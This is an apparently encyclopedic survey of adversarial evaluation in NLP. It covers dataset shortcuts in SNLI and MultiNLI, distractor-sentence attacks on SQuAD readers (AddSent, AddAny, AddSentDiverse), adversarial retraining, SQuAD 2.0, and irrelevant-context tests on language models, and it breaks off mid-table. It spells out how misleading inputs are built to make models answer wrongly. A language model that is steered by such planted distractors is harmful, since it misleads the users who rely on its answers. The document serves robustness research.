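# Distractor sentences and human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection in natural language processing

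## Reading comprehension, inference and the shortcuts in their datasets

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but a high score does not always show that a model has the skill being tested. One way to check is to add a distractor sentence, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but may draw a model to a wrong one. Another is adversarial data collection, in which people write new examples while a model answers them, and earn a reward when the model is wrong. Researchers tried distractor sentences on a large scale in 2017 and adversarial data collection in the years just after. Most of the early work concerned two tasks, reading comprehension and natural language inference, and a handful of datasets.

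### Answering a question from a passage

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and has to pick out the part of the passage that answers the question. The standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The researchers showed crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asked them to write up to five questions on each paragraph. Workers typed each question and then highlighted its answer in the paragraph. The interface blocked copying and pasting, and a prompt reminded workers to use their own words. The dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs.

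One passage in SQuAD explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". There are no multiple-choice options, so any run of words in the passage is a possible answer. In version 1.1, which most of the early experiments used, every question has an answer in its passage, so a model trained on it never has to identify questions that the passage leaves unanswered. Version 2.0, from 2018, added such questions.

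SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. It treats the prediction and the reference as unordered bags of words and counts the words they share. Precision $P$ is that count divided by the number of words in the prediction; recall $R$ is the same count divided by the number of words in the reference. Then

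$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model outputs "New York City". Two of the three predicted words are in the reference, so $P = 2/3$. Both reference words are in the prediction, so $R = 1$. F1 is therefore $(4/3)/(5/3) = 0.8$, while exact match is zero. Both scores ignore punctuation and articles. Each test question has several reference answers from different workers. The scorer keeps the highest score for each question, then averages over all questions. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100.

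"Human level" is a loose standard on SQuAD, because estimates of human performance differ by about ten points. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, which gave 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match. Most mismatches were over where an answer begins or ends ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). The public leaderboard later listed humans at 91.2 F1. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, used a different method and put human performance on SQuAD at 80.7.

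### Premise and hypothesis

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first really large NLI dataset, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. Its premises were photo captions. Crowdworkers read each caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For example, the instructions paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

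Annotators wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption, so the three labels are about equally common and random guessing gets about a third right. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label roughly a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority label 89% of the time.

SNLI's photo captions seldom involve time, belief or possibility, and by 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on the dataset. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore built MultiNLI, presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Much as for SNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis for each label. The training data and the "matched" test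 set cover five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on matched MultiNLI.

### BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa

Three model families recur in the experiments. The oldest is BiDAF, a network of about 2.6 million parameters that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. Its designers trained it directly for the task, and only its word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) had been learned beforehand from other text. The network compares every word of the passage with every word of the question, then gives each position in the passage a probability that the answer starts there and a probability that it ends there.

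*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) replaced this with two stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to fill in hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total. In fine-tuning, training continues from the resulting parameter values on a labelled dataset such as SQuAD or MultiNLI, with a small new output layer for the task. Fine-tuning takes an hour at most on one of Google's specialised chips, so one pre-trained network can be reused for many tasks.

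*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is essentially BERT with better training. It kept BERT's architecture and the task of predicting hidden words, but trained for longer on ten times as much text. The scores here are for single models on the development sets, which are held-out questions with public answers.

| Model | Year | SQuAD 1.1 exact match | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | MultiNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
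| BiDAF | 2016 | 67.7 | 77.3 | – |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | 84.1 | 90.9 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2019 | 88.9 | 94.6 | 90.2 |

An ensemble of BERT models reached 93.2 F1 on the SQuAD test set, above the human score on the leaderboard. All of these systems are now outdated, and findings about them apply to the technology of their period.

### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being what makes the answer right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy case. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement and fell to random guessing once position no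 longer went with shape. It had learned where stars are, and nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to the decision rule a model learns, and call the cue a shortcut feature.)

An ordinary test would have missed these shortcuts. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test portions, so a shortcut that works on the training portion also works on the test portion.

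An annotation artifact is a shortcut left in a dataset by the habits of the people who wrote its examples. NLI allows an unusually clean test for artifacts because each label describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Several groups ran this hypothesis-only experiment in 2018.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and two-word sequences, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

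Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten NLI datasets. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and no better on the other four. The largest relative gains over that baseline were on SNLI, where the network's accuracy was twice as high, and MultiNLI, where it was more than 50% higher. These were the only two of the ten datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write.

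Success of this sort does not always indicate a flaw in the data. On another of the six datasets, which contains statements about the participants in events, the network scored 86.6%, better than any published system that used both sentences. But some of those statements, such as the claim that certain experts "were sentient", are easy to judge from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias that is not strictly wrong.

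In SNLI the cues were cruder. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word $w$ and label $l$, the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

"Nobody" occurred 52 times in the counted hypotheses, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared in contradictions 88% of the time, "tall" in neutral hypotheses 93% and "instrument" in entailments 90%.

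These patterns probably arose because workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption about some activity, a worker can write that the person is sleeping. A neutral sentence can add a detail the caption leaves open, such as someone's height or the reason for an action, and an entailed one can replace a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". Gururangan and colleagues think "cat" is associated with contradiction because so many of the photos showed dogs. They also trace some habits to the instructions, whose worked example has "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed sentence and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick") in the neutral one. Length was also related to the label. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

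Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether full models, which also receive the premise, rely on the same cues. They divided each test set into the examples fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone ("easy") and those it had got wrong ("hard"), and ran three strong NLI models on both parts. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI the figures were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. DIIN's score on the hard part of SNLI is about twice what guessing would give, so it was using the premise, but its overall score overstated its ability.

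Removing the easy examples from a dataset does little to fix its shortcuts. If a researcher deletes the contradictions that contain "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, which creates a new artifact. Models also learn things they should know from the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the shortcuts stronger in the one direct comparison. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B (all models from 2023) nearly the same instructions the SNLI workers received. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written data. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

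The hypothesis-only test has become a routine check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21 to 29 for two models given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3 it gives for random guessing. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model in a training method meant to reduce the influence of artifacts.

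### The puzzle of 2017

The hypothesis-only results quantified an existing suspicion that benchmark scores overstated how well machines could read. Scores on SQuAD had risen quickly. When the dataset came out in June 2016, a simple statistical baseline scored 51.0 F1. By December an ensemble of BiDAF models had reached 81.1, and in 2017 the best system reached 84.7, while humans scored 91.2. The gap between machines and humans was even smaller on SNLI. Taken at face value, these scores meant that machines could read a paragraph nearly as well as a person.

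Few people who worked on the systems would have said they could read, and there were specific reasons for doubt. Poliak and colleagues recount that in a task where a model picks the right ending for a short story, a 2017 classifier matched the state of the art by looking only at the writing style of the two endings and ignoring the story. Other researchers had argued that a program could answer many SQuAD questions just by looking for a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question, close to words that also occur in the question. The dataset's own baseline is consistent with this. It picked the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time, though no one would have said a program of its kind could read. And since every passage contained an answer, a program that matched keywords was never penalized for being unable to tell when a passage didn't answer the question.

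On ordinary SQuAD passages, the sentence that shares the most words with the question very often contains the answer, so a keyword matcher will very often give the same answer as a careful reader. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, thought it unlikely that existing systems truly understood language, and tested them by adding to each passage a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it.

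## Distractor sentences in reading-comprehension passages

A SQuAD passage on Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway was 38 when he led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, an ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies that answer jointly) correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, and the ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

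The new sentence is about a different person, number and game, so the right answer is still Elway. But like the question, it mentions a quarterback, a number in the thirties and a bowl with a Roman numeral. Jia and Liang found a largely automatic way to produce such sentences, and in 2017 they tested sixteen published models on them.

### Adversarial accuracy and overstability

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function $A$ that takes an example (a passage $p$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$), and in some versions the model $f$ too, and returns an altered example $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the model's average F1 on the altered examples:

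$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),f\big)$$

Here $D$ is the test set and $v$ is the F1 score of the model's answer. The average is informative only if each altered example meets two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that a person would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$, because otherwise a model could lose marks for a correct answer. It must also be close to the original, or the adversary could substitute a harder question. Jia and Liang give no formula for closeness, but their adversaries add one sentence and change nothing else.

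The approach came from computer vision, where researchers had found that noise too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier change its label. Such a classifier is oversensitive, because its output changes when the content of the picture does not. The equivalent test for text would be to paraphrase the passage, but programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

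Jia and Liang used that fact to test for the opposite weakness, overstability, which is the failure to change an answer, or to reject a sentence, when a small edit has changed the meaning. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share nearly all their words but report different events. A model that accepts the second sentence as evidence about Tesla is overstable.

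All of Jia and Liang's adversaries add text $s$ to the end of a passage $p$, producing $p + s$, and leave the question and answer unchanged. They chose the end because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and one at the start would sit where readers expect the topic sentence. Jia and Liang call the choice somewhat arbitrary, but it mattered a great deal when they later tried to repair a model.

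### How AddSent builds a sentence

The main adversary, AddSent, is a four-step procedure that starts from the question. Jia and Liang illustrate it with "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a set of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, AddSent returns the example unaltered.
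2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had defined 26 types, such as person or abbreviation, and chosen one fake answer for each by hand. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About fifty handwritten grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
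4. People repair the result, because the rules often produce clumsy sentences. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence independently. Three more then remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the workers approved none, the original example stays in the test, so some examples counted in an AddSent score may contain no distractor.

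### Adversaries with more and less access

AddSent needs only the model's answers to a handful of altered passages. A variant called AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without using the model's answers, so every model gets the same test.

AddAny drops the requirement that the distractor be grammatical, and it needs far more access to the model. It searches for any ten-word string that misleads a particular model, starting from ten random common English words. Each pass visits the ten positions in random order. At each position, the program tries twenty randomly chosen common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that misleads the model most. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one, or after six passes. If the first three passes fail, the program adds four more random strings and searches from all of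 them in parallel. For a ten-word question, one pass over one string takes about 300 queries.

AddAny measures damage by the expected F1, which is the average F1 of all possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It therefore needs access to those probabilities. The F1 of the top answer alone would not show the effect of most single-word changes, because it stays the same until a different answer becomes the most probable. Most attacks on image classifiers had used even more access to the model, including its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input.

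AddAny and AddSent both borrow words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search as AddAny but uses only common words, to test whether a model still makes mistakes without words borrowed from the question.

Jia and Liang developed these methods on single-model and ensemble versions of BiDAF and an older network called Match-LSTM. They tested on 1,000 random questions from the SQuAD development set.

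| Adversary | Text added to the passage | Needed from the model | Average F1, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.6 |
| AddOneSent | A random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | A few answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, many queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words | Answer probabilities, many queries | 6.7 |

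In AddCommon, distractors made only of common words lowered the models' scores by almost thirty points, so vocabulary shared with the question can't fully explain their mistakes. It does explain a lot of them, since the same search lowered the BiDAF ensemble's score from 80.0 to 2.7 when it could also use words from the question.

### Sixteen models and a human control

Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used to develop it. Average F1 across all sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Mnemonic Reader scored highest, at 46.6. Jia and Liang guess that its extra layer for relating distant parts of a passage helped it find all the evidence for the real answer.

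Models that scored higher on ordinary SQuAD were little better at handling distractor sentences. The BiDAF ensemble scored 4.5 points higher than the single BiDAF model on the original questions, but no higher on AddSent (34.2 for the ensemble, 34.3 for the single model). Dynamic Chunk Reader was second from last on the original questions, with 69.3, but scored higher than both on AddSent, with 37.8.

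These scores would mean little if the added sentences also misled people, so Jia and Liang had three crowdworkers answer each question by copying text from the passage, and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

The AddOneSent figure is fairer because AddSent records the worst result over as many as five versions of a passage, and people make occasional mistakes on any version. If a group of three gets a question wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five such groups gets it wrong is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, even if all five see the same unaltered passage. AddOneSent uses one version per question, which avoids this effect. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost 29 on average, from 75.4 to 46.6.

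Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. One sentence could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had small grammatical errors, such as saying that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters". Jia and Liang found no string that contradicted the correct answer in 100 AddAny failures, so nearly all of the models' errors across the two checks were real.

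### Which questions the models got wrong

To separate the effect of the added sentence from ordinary mistakes, Jia and Liang looked only at questions a model had first answered exactly right. When one of the four main models then answered incorrectly under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, which fits the view that most human errors were ordinary mistakes.

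In 5% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so the predicted end could fall in the added sentence while the start stayed in the original text. The answer then included everything between them.

Small changes were enough to cause a failure. In 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble, the program had changed a name in 75, used an antonym in 33 and changed a number or date in 17 (some sentences had several changes). Crowdworkers' edits made a few of the sentences odder. When asked "How does Kenya curb corruption?" about a passage with the added sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", the model answered "corruption".

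The BiDAF ensemble resisted AddSent more often when a question copied a phrase from the passage or was short. Of the questions on which it resisted, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. Similarly, 32.7% of the first group had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of the second. Jia and Liang explain the effect of length by noting that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. The remaining words reappear in the distractor sentence, so a long question still shares many words with it, while a short one may share few.

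One would expect both patterns if the models were mostly comparing words. They still chose the correct answer when the text around it matched the question better than the added sentence did.

The AddSent sentences also worked on models they had not been chosen for. Sentences selected to fool the single Match-LSTM model lowered the single BiDAF model's score to 40.3, compared with 45.7 for a random approved sentence and 34.3 for sentences selected against BiDAF itself. AddAny's strings were much more specific to the model they targeted. Those that lowered the single BiDAF model's score to 4.8 left the BiDAF ensemble at 46.4 and the single Match-LSTM model at 58.4. AddAny evidently exploited peculiarities of one trained network, while AddSent exposed a weakness that all the models shared.

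### Retraining on distractors

An obvious fix is to train models on distractor sentences. Paying crowdworkers to edit a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps of AddSent and left the sentences unedited. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original data plus these unedited examples, and a second on the original data alone for comparison.

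The retrained model lost most of its advantage when the distractors changed slightly. It scored 70.4 on AddSent, where the comparison model scored 34.8, and did less than a point worse on ordinary questions (75.1 against 75.8). Jia and Liang then tested both models on AddSentMod, a version of AddSent with two superficial changes. They put the distractor sentence at the start of the passage and used a different list of fake answers, so that the stock fake person was "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the comparison model 34.3.

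Retraining the model against one shortcut had apparently taught it two others: ignoring the last sentence and rejecting a short list of names. Both worked well on its training data, where an added last sentence never contained the answer.

AddSentMod changes the distractor's position and the fake answers together, so it can't show which of the two rules mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested them separately. They used a stronger model, BiDAF with an additional attention layer and ELMo, which provides pre-trained word vectors that vary with context. This model was the third-best single model on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. They also wrote a more varied generator, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor sentence at a random place in the passage. Its fake answer is a random answer of the right type from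 elsewhere in SQuAD, so a model can't memorise a fixed list. Distractor examples made up a fifth of the data in both adversarial training sets. Results are reported as F1 scores.

| Training data | Original SQuAD | AddSent (at the end) | AddSent at the start | AddSent at a random place | AddSentMod (at the start, new fake answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
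| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The middle row shows that moving the distractor sentence from the end to the start caused most of the AddSent-trained model's drop in score, almost 28 points. Changing the fake answers as well lowered the score by five more. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the sentence was placed and whatever the fake answer was.

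Further experiments confirmed how closely a model can learn the distractor's position. Wang and Bansal trained one version on passages in which the distractor was always the sixth sentence. A typical SQuAD passage has about three to seven sentences, so the sixth is usually at or near the end. As they predicted, the model scored higher with a distractor at the end (77.7) than at the start (64.4).

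A smaller weakness remained in how the model handled antonyms. Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts, so "domestic" and "foreign" have similar vectors. Wang and Bansal added two markers to each word to show whether the other text (the question or the passage) contains a synonym or an antonym of it. On ordinary training data the markers hardly helped (44.6 on AddSent, up from 42.5), because SQuAD has few cases in which noticing an antonym changes the answer. Combined with AddSentDiverse, they raised the score to 78.9 and nearly eliminated the loss on ordinary questions. Most of the remaining errors were unrelated to distractors. In 88 cases the model had already been wrong on the original passage, and in 46 it chose an answer inside the added sentence.

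This is a better fix than Jia and Liang's, but all the adversarial tests in the table are variations on AddSent and alter the question in the same way. They show that a model can learn to reject this kind of sentence wherever it occurs, but not how the model would handle distractors written by a different method.

Pre-trained models can fail in the same way. *Power in Numbers* (2024) fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on SQuAD passages with one distractor sentence at the end. The model scored below 35 F1 when a passage had two or more distractors at the end, and below 26 when the distractors came at the start. Training with four or five distractors per passage raised most of these scores above 70, but the model still scored below 40 with a single distractor at the start, which the author could not explain.

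### Questions without an answer

Whereas Wang and Bansal varied the distractors, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) changed the task in *Know What You Don't Know*. They traced the problem to the guarantee that every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage. SQuAD 2.0 removed that guarantee by adding 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer.

SQuAD 2.0 leaves the passage unchanged and adds unanswerable questions that the text almost fits. This reverses the approach of AddSent, which keeps the question and adds a distractor sentence that almost fits it. Crowdworkers had to make each question relevant to the paragraph, so that counting shared words would not reveal it as unanswerable, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker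 asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", to which the Act is a tempting wrong answer. The workers were given the original SQuAD questions as examples of style, but no computer system answered their questions as they wrote.

Rajpurkar and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions labelled unanswerable. The writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21 of them, used an antonym in 20 and used a negation in nine. AddSent makes roughly the same kinds of changes. The largest group, with 24 questions, was subtler and asked for something the paragraph leaves open, such as who discovered the plague bacterium when the text says only who linked it to the Black Death. Seven questions were in fact answerable, so the labels contain some noise.

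SQuAD 2.0 requires a system to answer when it can and otherwise abstain. On an unanswerable question, a system gets full marks for abstaining and none for giving an answer. The best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems or people answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the worker who wrote the question had in mind.

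Rajpurkar and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the retraining results. For comparison with their human-written questions, they made a dataset automatically by applying Jia and Liang's word swaps to ordinary SQuAD questions so that the passage no longer answered them. They trained and tested the same kind of system on each dataset, and it reached 89.6 F1 with the automatic questions and 67.6 with the human-written ones. A model can learn to recognise questions produced by a fixed set of rules more easily than it can anticipate what human writers will do.

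Models that can abstain are open to a new kind of attack, which tries to make them return no answer when the passage contains one. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) describes a "negation attack" of this kind. It puts "not" before the first adjective of the question and turns the result into a distractor sentence that plainly contradicts what the question assumes.

### Later models on the same test

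The networks in the 2017 results learned question answering only from SQuAD. BERT and its successors did far better on AddSent without any training on distractors. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports the scores for three of them, and *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports those for DeBERTa, a later member of the BERT family.

| Reader | SQuAD 1.1 F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Source |
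|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | Jia and Liang |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | Jia and Liang |
| BERT-large | 90.3 | 73.7 | 80.3 | *Models in the Loop* |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.5 | 82.4 | 86.9 | *Models in the Loop* |
| ELECTRA-large | 94.4 | 85.0 | 89.0 | *Models in the Loop* |
| DeBERTa-large | – | 86.5 | 89.1 | *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* |
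| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | Jia and Liang |

The AddOneSent column is again the better one for comparing models with people. By 2021 the strongest model matched the human score on it. The added sentence still lowered that model's score more than it lowered people's, by 5.4 points compared with 3.4, but it had lowered BiDAF's by 30.

The improvement was part of a general trend. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested more than ninety SQuAD models on both adversaries. In a linear fit, each additional point on ordinary SQuAD went with about 1.5 more points on AddSent, so better models tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores. The relation was loose, and two models with the same SQuAD score could still differ a good deal in how easily an added sentence misled them. Ordinary SQuAD scores accounted for about 73% of the variation in AddSent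 scores, compared with 89% to 99% of the variation in scores on four new sets of ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles, news stories, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews.

Special training methods have improved scores less than larger and better pre-trained models have. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* used a method that perturbs a network's internal representations during training, and raised the AddSent score of the smaller version of BERT from 65.7 to 69.5 and that of DeBERTa-large from 86.5 to 87.3. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) closed 94.9% of a 16.6-point gap between SQuAD and AddSent by combining adversarial training, additional kinds of altered examples and a larger model. The largest gain came from increasing the model's size from 14 million to 110 million parameters. The paper attributes this partly to the larger network's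 capacity for "AddSent-specific adversarial patterns", which, given the AddSentMod results, is a reason for caution about how far the improvement generalizes.

In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a general-purpose language model that answers from a prompt without fine-tuning on SQuAD, on an automatic version of AddSentDiverse. With three worked examples in its prompt, the model fell from 89.6 F1 to 68.0. BERT fell from 87.1 to 32.5 and DeBERTa from 93.7 to 46.4. These two fine-tuned models started at about the same level or higher but lost more than twice as much. The scores are not comparable with those on AddSent, because a software toolkit generated the sentences without the crowdworkers who had checked the originals. Some of the lost points may come from added sentences that actually answer the question.

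By 2024, a single odd sentence no longer challenged models much, and researchers had moved on to longer and more plausible distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and added whole fake paragraphs giving an alternative chain of reasoning. On 250 examples, GPT-4 lost 7 F1 points with two fake paragraphs and 14 with four (from 91.1 to 77.0). It held up better than the other language models in the study. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one recovered at most about four points for two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

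The problem arises in practice when a system searches a document collection and passes the results to a language model, since searches also return text that is related to a question but doesn't answer it. *Sieve and Sage* (September 2026) measured the effect of individual misleading documents in this setting. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, adversarial passages cut a language model's accuracy from 35.1% to 24.6%. The starting accuracy is low, so the result is poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

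## Irrelevant text in problems given to large language models

AddSent worked because the models of 2017 chose their answers largely by comparing words. A large language model can write out a solution step by step, so an irrelevant sentence might instead mislead it by supplying a number or an operation that it uses in the calculation. Most tests of this use arithmetic word problems because it is easy to check that an added sentence leaves the answer unchanged.

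### Three kinds of irrelevant text

Text is irrelevant to a problem if neither deleting it nor changing its details would change the correct answer. The second condition excludes repeated facts, which can be deleted safely but would contradict the original if changed.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem as a worked example: Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many do they have together? Anna has 7, so the answer is 12. Adding any of the following three sentences to the problem does not change the answer.

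| Kind of text | Added sentence | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Liz's shoe size is 4. | 16, by adding 4 |
| On-topic but unused | Liz has 4 peaches. | 16, by adding 4 |
| Resembles a needed step | Four of Anna's apples are a bit smaller than average. | 8, by subtracting 4 |

The peaches come from an example by Shi and colleagues, and the shoe size follows one of their templates. The sentence about small apples is modeled on a test in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It describes the same apples as the question and seems to call for subtraction.

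Kinds of irrelevant text can overlap. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of school problems in Bangla, one question asks how many bolts of fibre a shirt needs, and the added text gives a price of $5 per bolt and a discount of $5. The price does not affect the number of bolts, but a discount in a problem usually has to be used in a calculation.

### One added sentence: GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues built their test, GSM-IC, from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. Their templates varied the sentence's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor" rather than "Ada"), and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. They checked by hand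 that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the solution. This produced 58,052 problems, of which they used a random sample of 4,000.

They tested two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The results below are for code-davinci-002. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a worked example with its intermediate steps, which the model imitates. In least-to-most prompting, the model first splits the problem into smaller questions. In program prompting, the model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it.

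| Prompting method | Original problems (%) | With an irrelevant sentence (%) | With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information (%) | Majority vote of 20 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| Chain of thought, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 64.3 |

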